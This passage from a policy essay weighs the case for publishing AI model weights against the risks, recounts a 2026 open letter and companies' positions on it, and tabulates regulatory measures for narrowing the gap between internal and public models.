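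Publishing the weights narrows the gap most, because nobody can then cut users off, raise the price or quietly make the model worse. Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, argue that sharing technology openly makes it more secure and helps the economy grow, and they fear new rules could ban open models by accident. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) blames fear of superintelligence for making AI less transparent and more concentrated.

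The strongest objection to releasing a model's weights is that the developer can't take them back. People who download the model can also remove its safeguards with further training. These risks matter much more for a model that designs viruses than for one that writes letters.

In July 2026 Nvidia organised an open letter defending open weights. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days late and Anthropic didn't sign, according to Masnick (2026) of the blog Techdirt. Anthropic said it had never called for a ban and wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. *Anthropic posted cringe on main* (Iaso, 2026) calls such tests a ban in all but name. They might become one if they required safeguards that users can't remove, since no open model could pass. Most open models would pass a test that measured only what a model can do.

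Gold would require developers to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public, but would exempt internal models. That would give users far more control over the models they get. It would probably also widen the gap, because developers would lose much of the income from a model as soon as they released it, and could avoid the loss by keeping the model internal. Making companies publish their old models would be safer but would achieve little, since open-weight models only four months behind are already available.

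### Which gap each measure would change

| Measure | What it would change | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on internal use | How much regulators know about the internal-public gap | The gap itself |
| Embedded evaluators | How well independent outsiders can measure the gap | The gap, and what the public learns if evaluators can't publish |
| A wait before research use | How fast internal models improve | Release dates, prices and usage limits |
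| Public release before research use | The release lag, and with it the internal-public gap | Abilities that safeguards block, and inequality in computing power |
| Public computing and compute budgets | The gap in computing power | Access to models that nobody outside can use |
| Wider trusted access | The gap in permission, for approved organisations | Ordinary users |
| Open-weight release | Users' dependence on the developer | The cost of running the model, and unreleased models |

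The waiting and release rules depend on the first two measures, because only someone inside a developer can tell which model helped with a piece of research. An evaluator with an employee's access could search the logs for requests that research teams sent to a model still in its waiting period. A regulator who gets quarterly summaries might not learn that a 60-day wait had been broken until the 60 days were over.
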